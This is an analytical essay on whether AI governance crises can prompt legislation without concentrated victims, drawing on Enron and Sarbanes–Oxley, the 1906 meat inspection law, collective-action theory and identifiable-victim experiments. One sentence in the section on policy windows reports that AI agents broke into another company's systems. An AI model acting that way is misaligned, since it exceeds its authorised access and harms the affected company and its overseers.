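# Whether AI governance crises lack the concentrated victims that drove past reforms

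## The claim that AI crises have no concentrated victims

Laws that restrain an industry often follow a scandal in it. The usual modern example in the United States is Enron, an energy-trading company that went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. Investors lost billions of dollars. Employees lost their jobs, and many also lost the retirement savings they held in Enron shares. Within eight months Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which put new duties on executives, boards and auditors.

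Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence have also had scandals. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Two directors who had voted to fire him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, then left the board, and Congress passed no law in response.

A breakdown of leadership, oversight or safety control at such a company is an AI governance crisis. Some people doubt that these crises can ever lead to law as Enron did, because nobody stands in the place of Enron's ruined employees. Their argument has three steps:

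1. Congress passed Sarbanes–Oxley because Enron had left behind identifiable people who had lost a great deal, and laws of that weight need such people.
2. Crises at AI companies leave no such people behind. The harm is speculative (someone predicts it, but it has not happened) or diffuse (so many people share it that few have reason to organise against it).
3. So crises at AI companies will not produce comparable law unless one of them causes a material disaster.

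The first step assumes more than Enron can support. Enron had left people with losses when the law passed, but this does not show that the law would have failed without them, let alone that every law of its kind needs them. "Comparable law" is also ambiguous. If it means a binding federal statute, the conclusion is a bold forecast that could still prove correct. If it includes state laws, the conclusion is much easier to refute.

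The second step fits the OpenAI crisis rather well. The people who came out of it worst were directors who lost their seats. Two of them and some lawyers have drawn lessons from the crisis, but they do not amount to a constituency for reform. *Governance must keep pace with innovation* quotes the former directors, Toner and McCauley, as saying that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Fan and Nguyen, in a Harvard law and technology journal, propose that corporate law require AI start-ups to have a safety committee on the board.

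Writers who compare AI companies to Enron mostly discuss the remedy. An essay at Tech Policy Press on the lessons of Enron warns against superficial audits and argues that auditors should be independent of the people whose technology they assess. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on audits of AI developers, a meaningful step, but expects oversight to begin too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. The argument about victims concerns whether Congress would pass such a remedy at all unless people had first been ruined.

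### What the word "victims" covers

Victims can differ in at least six ways. They are identifiable when someone can name them and tell their stories, rather than only count them. They are concentrated when each loses a lot from one event and they belong to a recognisable group, such as one firm's employees. They may be many or few, and their losses may be past or still to come. The cause may be the company's own conduct or a stranger's use of its product. Victims may also be organised, in a union or a parents' group that can hire lawyers and visit legislators.

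Enron's employees had all of the first five of these properties, so the case gives little evidence about which of them led Congress to act.

In the 1906 reform of American meat inspection, the concentrated victims, the people the law protected and the organised party were three different groups. Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, a novel about the workers in Chicago's meatpacking plants, that year, and by 30 June the United States had a new meat inspection law. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, a partisan newsletter piece that uses the episode as a warning about AI regulation, recounts that readers passed over the workers and worried about the meat. Sinclair complained that he had aimed at the public's heart and "by accident I hit it in the stomach". The workers were concentrated victims whose own employers had already hurt them, but the law protected people who ate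 meat, a huge and unorganised group, few of whom could have traced an illness to a particular tin. The large packers were the organised party. They had supported federal inspection since 1891 because it opened European markets to them, and they won the main dispute over the new law when the Treasury, rather than the packers, was made to pay the inspectors.

### Waiting for a disaster

The bluntest statement that regulation needs victims comes second hand. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, has several times described a conversation with the chief executive of a leading AI company, whom he does not name. In February 2026, according to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, Russell said that this executive found the scenarios so grim "that the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster",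 because governments would then regulate. Russell repeated the story a few months later on a podcast with Nils Gilman. Gardels quotes Russell at more length in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*. In that account, the executive expects no government to step in before such a disaster, and calls it the best case because the alternative is continued inaction and then a "much bigger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe".

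The two accounts agree, which is some reason to trust them. But they report the forecast of one unnamed man, who runs a company that the regulation would bind. His forecast is good evidence of what industry leaders expect and rather poor evidence of how Congress works.

The claim is also more about scale than about concentrated victims. Gilman, in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, reports what Russell thought might qualify: an engineered pathogen, or a cyberattack that cut off a whole country's electricity, or shut its banks and payments for weeks, and so killed people who rely on hospitals or regular supplies of medicine. Russell estimated that Chernobyl itself took around four thousand lives and cost roughly a trillion dollars. Most of those four thousand are projected later deaths from cancer; only a few dozen of the dead can be named, many of them plant workers and firefighters. So the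 disaster the executive had in mind would have to be large and impossible to deny, but it need not produce victims like Enron's. The comparison is still in use. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, reported the same warning in November from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI.

A better reason to think reform needs concentrated victims is that a law's burdens can arrive before its benefits. Another Tech Policy Press essay, on the state of AI policy, observes that rules for a future technology impose reporting duties and paperwork at once, while a law against future risks is unlikely to make anyone's life tangibly better soon. Legislators who voted for Sarbanes–Oxley could point to the constituents it was meant to help, but those who vote for a frontier-safety law, which requires developers of the most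 capable general-purpose models to disclose, assess or limit risks of catastrophe, have no such beneficiaries and face opponents who can calculate what it will cost them. Inexpensive safeguards face the same problem. *Best practices already exist*, an essay that argues against waiting for a disaster, notes that no government requires DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders to stop someone from buying the makings of a virus.

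Events in September 2026 further support the claim. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all endorsed a slower pace of development, and members of both parties had bills ready. Yet WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI legislation could not be rushed. It also reports that President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", a word a president could hardly have used for the loss of pensions at Enron.

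### Scandal, advocate and bill

Another reading of Enron is that reform passed mainly because of timing. On this view, a law needs a scandal that catches everyone's attention, a bill that is ready, and a policy entrepreneur, a person or group that prepares a proposal and pushes it when an opening appears. Ruined pensioners are then one source of attention among several. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, took this view in a 9 September 2026 essay titled "The AI Policy Window Is Open", which Malone News quotes. Its last section called on readers to use the window. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* recommends preparing for such a window by drafting rules that have no chance today and keeping them for an incident. That incident might be "a stunning new capability or a high-profile AI failure", neither of which has to hurt anyone.

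Events in the week of Lehane's essay give this view some support. A day before the essay, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned publicly with a warning that AI could escape human control. His resignation injured nobody, but according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026), it drew a broader response than earlier warnings by AI company staff, including from lawmakers who seldom join debates about AI. Ted Cruz, the Republican whose Senate committee oversees the Commerce Department, said he was working on a bill about catastrophic risks, and six House members from both parties had proposed compulsory security audits in July. AI agents from OpenAI had added to the alarm that summer by breaking into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, but neither event had victims comparable to Enron's pensioners.

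These calls are still far from becoming law, however. The House had one week left before a break that would last until after the midterm elections. Leicht, in *Seductive Salience*, argues that once some aspect of AI becomes a prominent political issue, its politics become volatile, follow the wider public mood and become detached from the merits of the policy. If he is right, a carefully prepared bill may lose to a cruder one when the opportunity arises. Policy entrepreneurs also have their own interests. Lehane works for a company that the law would regulate, and Malone News compares the AI companies to the meatpackers of 1906, who could absorb the cost of inspection more easily than their small competitors could. That comparison deserves checking, even by readers who don't share the newsletter's hostility to regulation.

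### Victims outside the boardroom

Other critics dispute the argument's second step rather than its point about Enron. They say AI already has victims, though not of its boardroom crises. The best known of these critics is Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. In *Slippery slop*, she points to many lawsuits against AI companies under long-standing law on defective products, negligence and consumer protection, several of which judges have found viable at the initial stage. *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026), a preprint, cites suicides linked to chatbot conversations and hospital admissions for psychosis associated with AI. Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, argues more broadly that the problems AI development causes are "widespread and multiplying", and that none of them involves a machine that kills everyone.

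If this is right, the claim that AI crises have no concentrated victims holds only for crises in the boardroom. A family that has lost someone after months of chatbot conversations is as identifiable as any Enron employee, and its loss is greater.

If law does follow these victims, the likely result is statutes about chatbots and their users, and none about who controls a frontier AI company or whether its safety tests are honest. That is roughly what one would expect from the original argument, so the reply is a weaker objection than it might appear. The preprint tries to connect the deaths to the governance failures by tracing both to companies that report on their own products with no outside verification and no personal liability for misstatements. On this account, a single disclosure law could address both. The diagnosis seems plausible to me, but it is far less clear that a legislator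 moved by a suicide would propose a disclosure law.

Khan also blames the lack of a federal AI law on the amount of money in politics, which she thinks has left a Congress where even popular bipartisan measures fail or never get a vote. If that is the obstacle, a lack of victims does not explain the missing law, and more victims would do little to get one passed.

### Acting before the harm

Russell reports the executive's forecast but does not treat it as a reason to wait. In remarks carried by Fortune (2026), he called it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies play Russian roulette with everyone on earth. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he proposes that developers should have to show a system is safe before they release it, as the makers of aeroplanes and medicines do. Carson (2026), in *The people building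 the most powerful AI*, likewise urges Congress to act before it is too late.

Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* supplies the best argument for this view. The law lets companies take risks with other people's safety on the understanding that someone can pay for the damage later, through insurance, bonds or compensation funds. Nobody can pay for a catastrophe afterward, so the only tools left are licensing, tests before release and a legal power to halt the work. If a legislature waits for victims before using them, the harm will already be beyond repair.

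All of this concerns what lawmakers should do, whereas the argument from Enron is a forecast of what they will do. A person can consistently accept both, and the unnamed executive perhaps does. The comparison with medicines also helps less than Russell would like, because Congress did not require manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe until 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed about a hundred people.

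Some evidence suggests that governments can act early. In June 2026, by Gilman's account, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 three days after release because tests had shown alarming cyberattack abilities. The government was reacting to a test result, with no known victims. It lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later, and a department's order is a much smaller step than a statute, so the episode shows only that fear without victims can produce some action.

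An AI catastrophe might also kill members of Congress, whereas the Enron scandal did not threaten their lives. Members who believed the warnings about AI would have a personal stake in preventing such a catastrophe, as they do in preventing a war, and might not need a grieving constituent to persuade them. A near miss, an event that reveals a danger but does little damage (often called a "warning shot" in AI debates), could be enough to convince them, but it could also leave them thinking that the safeguards had worked.

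### Four questions for each case

The four views lead to different expectations, so past scandals and recent AI cases can help to decide between them. Counting laws will not do it alone. Most bills die, with or without victims behind them, and a bill that fails after a crisis without victims is therefore weak evidence that victims were what it lacked. A law that passes without any is stronger evidence on the other side. Each case needs answers to the same questions:

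1. Whom did the event harm, and how? The answer has to distinguish a few people who lost everything from a public that lost a little each, and harm by the company from harm by someone who misused its product.
2. Had the harm happened by the time lawmakers acted, or were they responding to a near miss or a prediction?
3. Who carried the demand for law? Victims sometimes campaign for themselves. At other times officials, companies or advocates do the work and mention the victims in speeches.
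4. What passed, and did it serve the people whom the event had harmed? Chicago's packing workers got a famous novel and a law about meat.

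## Why identifiable losers might move lawmakers

People who have lost a great deal can influence a legislature by campaigning for a law, or simply by having a story that makes other people want one. Economists and political scientists have mostly studied the campaigning, while psychologists have mostly studied the stories. One can happen without the other, as it did with Chicago's packing workers.

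### Who organises

The standard theory of campaigning comes from *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) by the American economist Mancur Olson. Olson argued that people with a common interest often will not band together to pursue it, even when every one of them would gain. Many political scientists of the time had assumed that they would. A law protects people whether or not they fought for it, so each person does best by leaving the work to others, and if everyone reasons this way, nobody does it.

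Whether a group organises depends on how much each member has at stake. Suppose a campaign costs C and would bring a group benefits worth V, of which one member would receive the share s. That member has reason to pay for the whole campaign alone if s × V is greater than C. This condition is easy to meet in an industry of five equal companies, where s is one fifth, but almost never holds in a group of a million people, where s is one millionth. Olson thought large groups could still organise if the organiser offered members something that outsiders don't get, such as a union's protection at work or a professional society's cheap insurance. In *Regulating AI*, Callander (2025) concludes from Olson that the weight of the interest groups on either side is a better guide to political outcomes than opinion polls.

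Suppose an industry's misconduct costs people $2 billion, a law could prevent the entire loss, and a campaign for that law costs $4 million.

| Who bears the loss | Stake per person | Campaign cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 employees of one firm | $100,000 | $200 |
| 100 million savers | $20 | 4 cents |
| 100 million people who face a 1% chance of losing $200 billion between them | a 1% chance of losing $2,000, or $20 on average | 4 cents |

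An employee with $100,000 at stake will go to meetings and call a senator's office, but a saver with $20 at stake will not spend an afternoon reading a bill, and collecting four cents from each saver would cost more than it raised. The people in the last row have the same average stake as the savers, but no bank statement shows it. In 99 cases out of 100 the loss never happens, and the campaigners then appear to have been wrong. Someone who dislikes risk would pay more than $20 to remove it, and much more if the threat were death, but would still gain by leaving the work to others.

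Now suppose the law would cost five companies $200 million each. Any one of them could spend $4 million on a campaign against it and still save $196 million if the campaign succeeded. In every row of the table, the law prevents twice as much loss as it imposes, yet only the employees are likely to fight for it.

Even the employees fail Olson's strict test, since none of them would gain $4 million. But they share an employer, and perhaps a union or a pension plan, so an organiser can reach them with one mailing list. A lawyer who works for a share of the winnings may also have a big enough stake to organise them. Belonging to a recognisable group matters, as well as having lost a lot.

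The example also makes the theory look stronger than it is, because it assumes the law can prevent the employees' loss. By the time Congress acts after a scandal, the money has usually gone, and a law to prevent future fraud does not repay past victims. A purely self-interested victim would sue for compensation and leave reform to people who still have something to lose. When victims do campaign for prevention, as bereaved parents have done by testifying about chatbots, they probably act from grief, anger or a wish to spare others. Olson's theory therefore explains very well why companies resist a law, but it is rather poor at explaining why people who are already ruined would demand one.

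### Laws without an organised constituency

Olson's reasoning also did not easily explain the American consumer and environmental laws of the 1960s and 1970s, which imposed costs on well-organised industries for the benefit of an unorganised public. James Q. Wilson, a political scientist, tried to explain them in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). He sorted policies by whether people see the costs and the benefits as concentrated on a few or spread over many.

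| | Benefits to a few | Benefits to many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs to a few** | Interest-group politics: unions against employers over labour law | Entrepreneurial politics: car makers against rules on safety |
| **Costs to many** | Client politics: a subsidy for one industry | Majoritarian politics: old-age pensions for nearly everyone |

A frontier-safety law falls in the same category as the car safety rules because a handful of developers would pay for the tests, reports and audits, while the benefit, if the law worked, would go to everyone alive and future generations. A federal bill that displaced state AI laws and put little in their place would be closer to client politics, since a few companies would gain and the public would bear any resulting risk.

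Wilson thought that laws of the entrepreneurial kind need someone to act for people who have not organised. This policy entrepreneur uses a scandal or crisis to rouse the public and put the industry on the defensive. The usual example is Ralph Nader, a lawyer who accused American car makers of neglecting safety. Almost fifty thousand people a year were dying on the roads in the mid-1960s, and Congress had tolerated similar numbers for decades. Then in 1966 it came out that General Motors had hired private detectives to look into Nader's personal life, and the company's president apologised to him at a Senate hearing. Congress passed a car safety law that September. The scandal centred on an advocate who had not been in a crash himself.

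On Wilson's account, concentrated victims are useful to a policy entrepreneur but not indispensable. This weakens the claim that laws like Sarbanes–Oxley cannot pass without ruined victims. It does not show that entrepreneurs often succeed without them, because Wilson's scheme sorts policies and does not measure how often entrepreneurs succeed. The sorting also depends on how people see a policy, which advocates can try to change. Parents, for instance, can easily picture their own child benefiting from a rule about chatbots and teenagers.

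### Does a near miss count?

The idea that reform depends on timing comes largely from the political scientist John Kingdon, whose 1984 book examined how issues reach the government's agenda. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarises his theory. Kingdon described three streams of activity that run side by side: problems competing for policymakers' attention, solutions that specialists have already worked out, and politics, meaning party control, the preferences of interest groups and the national mood. When the streams come together, a window opens briefly and advocates can push their solution through it.

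Kingdon argues that problems seldom get attention by themselves. They need a push, which may come from a crisis or disaster, a symbol that catches on, or "the personal experience of a policy maker". Of these, only a disaster necessarily has victims. A senator whose mother lost her savings to a voice-cloning scam might help a bill as much as thousands of victims the senator has never met.

Kingdon left his term "focusing event" rather loose, and Thomas Birkland, who studies the politics of disasters, tightened it in 1997. DeLeo and colleagues, who include Birkland, quote his definition. A potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, and policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. It is harmful or reveals "the possibility of future harms", and those harms "are or could be concentrated on a definable geographical area or community of interest".

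So a near miss qualifies as a focusing event. The encyclopedia article *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* also describes focusing events as revealing both current and potential future harms. If an AI agent got into the controls of one city's waterworks and did no damage, the event would meet the definition because everyone could see whom the agent might have poisoned.

The definition still gives concentration some role. A prediction that AI might kill everyone does not obviously meet it, partly because nothing has happened and humanity as a whole is hardly a definable community. Slow harms do not fit well either. DeLeo and colleagues conclude that even COVID-19, which had killed more than two million people when they wrote and dominated the agendas of Congress and the press, was not a focusing event in the classic sense, because it was neither sudden nor confined to one place. Gradual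 job losses from AI would have the same problem and would have to reach lawmakers as statistics.

Meeting the definition gets a problem attention but guarantees nothing more, which is why Birkland calls these events "potential". School shootings are the hardest case for the view that victims produce laws. The victims are identifiable children from a single school, and each shooting dominates the agenda. Yet DeLeo and colleagues note that these shootings rarely change policy, because the conflict is so bitter that each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem. By contrast, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act the following year. DeLeo and colleagues also report that single events tend not to open windows for policy change, and that experience of a problem usually has to build up over several events. If one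 AI incident does not lead Congress to act, that is therefore weak evidence about whether the next one will.

Companies take part in the debate that follows an event. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that groups often work to widen or contain an issue after an event. Congress and the public may well learn of an AI incident at the same time, but a company that discovered it in its own logs will have had days or weeks to prepare its account.

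### Experiments on identifiable victims

Psychologists have tested the idea that people care more about a particular victim than about a number. In 1987 the public sent over $700,000 to the family of Jessica McClure, a small child who had fallen into a well in Texas. The same money spent on preventive health care might have saved hundreds of children. Anecdotes like this leave it unclear what moved the donors, because the public usually knows an identified victim's face, age and family.

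*Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) reports a laboratory game in which students gave more to a victim who had already been chosen, even though nobody learned who the victim was. Each of the 76 students received $10 in tokens, and half then lost the money by drawing a card. Those who kept theirs could give some of it to a loser whose number they drew from a bag. Some drew the number just before they decided how much to give, and others just after. Students who drew first gave $3.42 on average and the others gave $2.12, a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations.

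The gap was smaller outside the laboratory. The researchers paid 234 people around Pittsburgh $5 each to fill in a survey, then handed them a letter from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses. The letter described four families and asked for a donation toward a house for one of them. People gave an average of $2.93 when told that the charity had already chosen the family, but not which one, and $2.33 when told that it had yet to choose. The 60-cent difference is about a quarter of a standard deviation and only just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance.

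This result is more relevant to AI than an experiment with photographs would be, because Enron's losers were already determined when Congress debated the law that followed, while the victims of a predicted AI catastrophe are not. Earlier research that Small and Loewenstein review also suggests that concentration has a separate effect. People see a disease that kills 100 people out of a group of 100 as a calamity, but are much less disturbed by one that kills 100 people across a whole country.

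The best-known experiments are in a later paper, *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006). The researchers again paid people $5 and invited them to give some of it away, this time to Save the Children. In the first of four studies, with 121 participants, some read about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old in Mali, and saw her picture, while others read figures about millions of people short of food. Those who read about Rokia gave $2.83 on average, and those who read the figures gave $1.17. When the researchers explained beforehand that people tend to favour identifiable victims, gifts to Rokia fell to $1.36, and gifts to the millions hardly changed. The type of victim accounted for about 6% of the variation in giving.

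In another of the studies, with 159 participants, people who saw Rokia's story and the figures together gave $1.43 on average, while those who saw only the story gave $2.38. If that carried over to politics, campaigners who attach one family's loss to a larger argument about AI risk could weaken the story without strengthening the argument.

It is seriously doubtful that the effect exists, at least in general. Lee and Feeley pooled 41 results from 22 experiments in a 2016 meta-analysis and found a correlation of only 0.05 between identification and helping, or 0.25% of the variation. The effect was reliable mainly under narrow conditions, such as a photograph of a single poor child who bore little blame. FORRT's public atlas of replications, in its entry *Sympathy and callousness*, lists one attempt to repeat the Rokia study, by Maier and colleagues in 2024, and marks it as failed. They estimated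 the effect as zero to three decimal places, with an upper limit of 0.3% of the variation.

Maier's group also reanalysed Lee and Feeley's data, and Gilad Feldman, a co-author of the replication, reports the result in a signed peer review. After a correction for journals' preference for positive findings, the correlation dropped to 0.002, and the data were about fifteen times more likely if the effect did not exist than if it did. Feldman is defending his own group's work, and he describes the replication as conceptual, meaning it tested the same idea without copying the procedure exactly. But he also points out that the three largest experiments in the original collection, one of them with 12,802 participants, had found almost no effect. A separate replication of another classic experiment on single victims, with about 2,000 participants, found no difference either. An argument about Congress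 should not treat the identifiable victim effect as well established.

### From a small gift to a statute

Even a solid effect on donations would not transfer easily to legislatures. A donor decides alone, in a minute or two, and gives from a windfall, while a legislator decides over months, hears from party leaders and lobbyists, and mostly places the burden on other people. Small and colleagues found that careful thought reduces sympathy for an identified victim, and legislators usually give a statute a lot of thought before passing it.

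A statute is also a rule for people in general, and there is some evidence that sympathy affects general rules differently from decisions about one person. *The Critical Link Between Tangibility and Generosity* cites research in which physicians were more likely to recommend extra tests and in-person visits when they considered one patient than when they set policy for such patients as a group. Individual stories can even work against a policy. In experiments by the political scientist Shanto Iyengar, viewers held the poor more responsible for their poverty after watching television news reports about one poor person than after watching reports about poverty as a national problem. A story about one teenager and a chatbot might similarly lead people to blame the parents.

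Anger at a scandal may matter as much as pity for its victims. Small and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people felt angrier at an identified wrongdoer than at an unidentified one, and punished more severely as a result. If that finding is sounder than the one about victims, though no evidence here shows that it is, a crisis with a recognisable culprit could create demand for a law even without a recognisable victim. An AI crisis could have such a culprit, because AI companies' chief executives are at least as famous as Enron's were.

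Victims can also affect a legislature in ways that have little to do with sympathy. They can testify, force a company to hand over documents by suing it, and make a vote against a bill embarrassing. Experiments with $5 gifts don't measure any of this, so the experiments' weakness does not prove that victims are politically unimportant. Evidence that victims matter has to come from the history of legislation.

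### Which AI risks people say they would act on

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested more directly which dangers of AI might make Americans put pressure on politicians. They surveyed 1,063 people in the United States over two days in October 2025, using 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four messages picked at random. They chose the message most likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative, and the one least likely to. The repeated choices rank the messages and show how much they differ in how likely they are to prompt action.

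Messages about jobs were the most persuasive on average, and messages about children also did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. Respondents tended to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk (here, the risk that AI wipes out humanity) as the least persuasive, and existential risk came last.

The most speculative harm did worst, as the argument from Enron would predict, but the winning theme, job loss to AI, does not involve identifiable victims. It is partly a prediction, and the losses would be spread across the whole economy, but respondents can imagine losing their own jobs. The message closest to one victim's testimony, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", did so badly that it pulled down the average for mental health. The test therefore suggests that a personal stake motivates people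 more than somebody else's story does, which is closer to Olson's argument than to the results of the Rokia experiments.

Search data in the same paper support the opposite view. Worldwide Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through a widely reported statement on extinction in 2023 and an international summit on AI safety that November. They rose in late August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California. The researchers acknowledge that searches are a crude measure of political interest, but people seem to have connected a named victim with regulation.

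The test has several limitations. It measured which message people preferred, so it cannot show that even the best one would get anybody to sign a petition. It included only three of the many possible messages about extinction. According to the abstract, existential risk performed worst "across all demographics", but in the results section it ranked worst or second-worst for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. In focus groups, people worried about jobs rarely connected the worry with politics, and often thought they were responsible for retraining. The researchers work for organisations that campaign or advise on such questions, and had a practical interest in finding a message that works. The survey also predates the resignation and the break-ins of 2026, which may have made loss of control seem less remote.

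Trippenbach and colleagues hope that pressure over everyday harms will lead to wider rules. A law prompted by suicides could require testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also help against catastrophe. They concede that such a law might only set age limits for chatbots, and the survey does not test which outcome is more likely.

### An industry that grows while lawmakers wait

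If lawmakers do need victims before they act, the delay may also make regulation harder to pass. Callander, a political economist at Stanford, describes the regulation of a new technology as a race. Lawmakers often cannot learn what harm a technology does until people use it widely, but wide use also makes the industry bigger and gives it more political power. By the time lawmakers know which rules they want, the companies may be strong enough to block them.

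According to Callander, an industry's political strength depends on how many votes it can deliver through its workers and suppliers, how sympathetic the public finds it, how much money it has and where its voters live. A high market value does not automatically give an industry these advantages, but it can do so quickly. The cryptocurrency industry, for example, used the huge valuations of its largest firms to become the biggest political contributor in the 2024 American elections.

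Victims could alter this race by making the public less sympathetic to the industry, but they would do little to reduce its money or the jobs it provides. Enron was bankrupt when Congress voted on Sarbanes–Oxley and in no position to fight the bill, whereas an AI company would still have its revenue and lobbyists after a near miss. A bill that could have passed in 2023 after a modest scandal might need a much worse one a few years later.

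Callander's chapter is a theoretical sketch and contains no data on AI lobbying. It also tends to treat the industry as a single opponent of regulation, although large companies sometimes welcome it, as the meatpackers did in 1906. Callander wants to encourage divisions within the industry, because companies that lobby against one another reveal what they know about the technology. He also suggests giving a government agency clear authority over AI in advance, and asks how the finance industry would look if Congress had created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau before the malpractice of the 2000s rather than after. But creating an agency early also takes a statute, and its sponsors would have to find the votes without the help of a scandal.

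## Enron, WorldCom and the Sarbanes–Oxley Act

Shareholders scattered across the country bore most of the losses that preceded the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. Many held their stock through a fund and may not have known they owned it. Enron's employees are the victims people remember, but they bore only a small share of the losses, and the Act did less for them than for shareholders.

### Who lost what

Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001 and dismissed about 4,000 people the next day, most of them in Houston. Many of its employees also lost retirement savings. Employees paid part of their wages into a 401(k) retirement plan, and Enron added contributions in its own shares, which employees could not sell until they turned 50. Many had also put their own contributions into Enron shares, so by the end of 2000 these made up about 60% of the plan's assets. The share price fell from $90 in the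 summer of 2000 to less than a dollar by the time of the bankruptcy.

| Who | Approximate loss | How concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Enron staff dismissed on 3 December 2001 | 4,000 jobs | One employer, mostly one city |
| Members of Enron's retirement plan | $1 billion, or about $50,000 each | One employer, one plan |
| Florida's public pension fund | $300 million | One organised investor, but under 1% of its assets |
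| All Enron shareholders | $60 billion | Scattered |
| WorldCom staff | 17,000 jobs | One employer, many cities |
| All WorldCom shareholders | $180 billion | Scattered |

These figures are rough, and shareholder losses are measured from the peak share price, which was high partly because of the fraud and partly because of the stock market boom of the late 1990s. Someone who bought Enron at $20 and never sold lost $20 a share in savings and $70 in paper gains.

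The members of the retirement plan were concentrated victims in the full sense. They had one employer, the plan's administrator had a list of their names, and some had lost nearly everything. Charles Prestwood, a retired pipeline worker, told a Senate committee that December that he had lost $1.3 million. Yet the plan's losses came to less than 2% of Enron shareholders' total losses. Florida's pension fund was an organised investor with its own lawyers, but it had spread its money so widely that it lost only a small share of its assets on Enron, and the state still owed its retirees the same pensions.

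The dismissed employees organised and, with help from the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of unions, won up to $13,500 each in severance pay in bankruptcy court in 2002. Olson's theory would roughly predict this, since they could get money from a court but not from a new law on auditing.

The employees of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that had audited Enron, were another concentrated group, and they got nothing. The firm had about 28,000 employees in the United States, and most of them lost their jobs in 2002, after prosecutors charged it with obstructing justice by shredding Enron documents. Staff held rallies that spring to ask the government to drop the charges, and it refused. Their losses were heavy and easy to see, but the public blamed their firm, so politicians had little reason to take up their cause.

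WorldCom, a long-distance telephone company, disclosed on 25 June 2002 that it had recorded $3.8 billion of ordinary running costs as investments, which made its profits look far larger than they were. Within days it began to cut 17,000 jobs. Its shareholders had already lost almost everything. The share price had peaked at over $60 in 1999, during the boom in telephone and internet stocks, and had fallen below a dollar before the disclosure. The scandal therefore did little further damage to WorldCom's investors, but it gave them, and everyone else whose shares had fallen, somebody to blame.

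### How far the bill had got before WorldCom

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2001 | Enron files for bankruptcy |
| 12 December 2001 | The House Financial Services Committee holds its first hearing on Enron |
| 24 April 2002 | The House passes a bill by Michael Oxley, a Republican, 334–90 |
| 18 June 2002 | The Senate Banking Committee approves a stricter bill by its chairman, Paul Sarbanes, a Democrat, 17–4 |
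| 25 June 2002 | WorldCom discloses its false accounts |
| 15 July 2002 | The Senate passes the Sarbanes bill, 97–0 |
| 21 July 2002 | WorldCom files for bankruptcy |
| 25 July 2002 | Both chambers pass the final text, the House 423–3 and the Senate 99–0 |
| 30 July 2002 | President George W. Bush signs it |

*The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano, 2005) gives the fullest account of these months. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, is a critic of the Act, but she documents the votes, hearings and speeches in enough detail for readers to form a different opinion of it.

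The two bills agreed that accountants needed a new regulator. Oxley's bill left the regulator's design to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the stock market, and the accounting profession supported it. Democrats offered a stricter substitute, which failed by 202 votes to 219. Many of them then voted for Oxley's weaker bill. Romano thinks this was an easy choice, because members would have had trouble explaining to voters in November that they had opposed the bill for being too mild.

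Sarbanes wanted the statute itself to set up the regulator, and he wanted to stop auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit. His party controlled the Senate by a single vote, so he also needed Republicans. He took until the end of May to write a bill that every Democrat on his committee would accept, and then several more weeks to win over Michael Enzi, the only certified accountant in the Senate. Enzi's condition was that accountants could hold up to two seats on the new regulator's board. Six of the committee's ten Republicans voted for the bill, although Phil Gramm, the senior Republican, had tried to block it with 77 amendments.

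A week before WorldCom's disclosure, the House had passed a mild bill and a Senate committee had approved a stricter one with votes from both parties. Enron had been enough to get reform that far, but the stricter bill still had no date for a vote. Tom Daschle, the Senate majority leader, could offer only some time after the August recess, and in early June the bill's opponents were telling *The New York Times* that Enron's moment had passed. After WorldCom's disclosure, Daschle predicted eighty votes for the bill and moved it up to July.

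Romano says in a footnote that the Senate did not act until WorldCom had filed for bankruptcy, but her own dates contradict this. WorldCom's disclosure had already revived the bill, which the Senate debated from 8 to 15 July and voted on six days before the filing.

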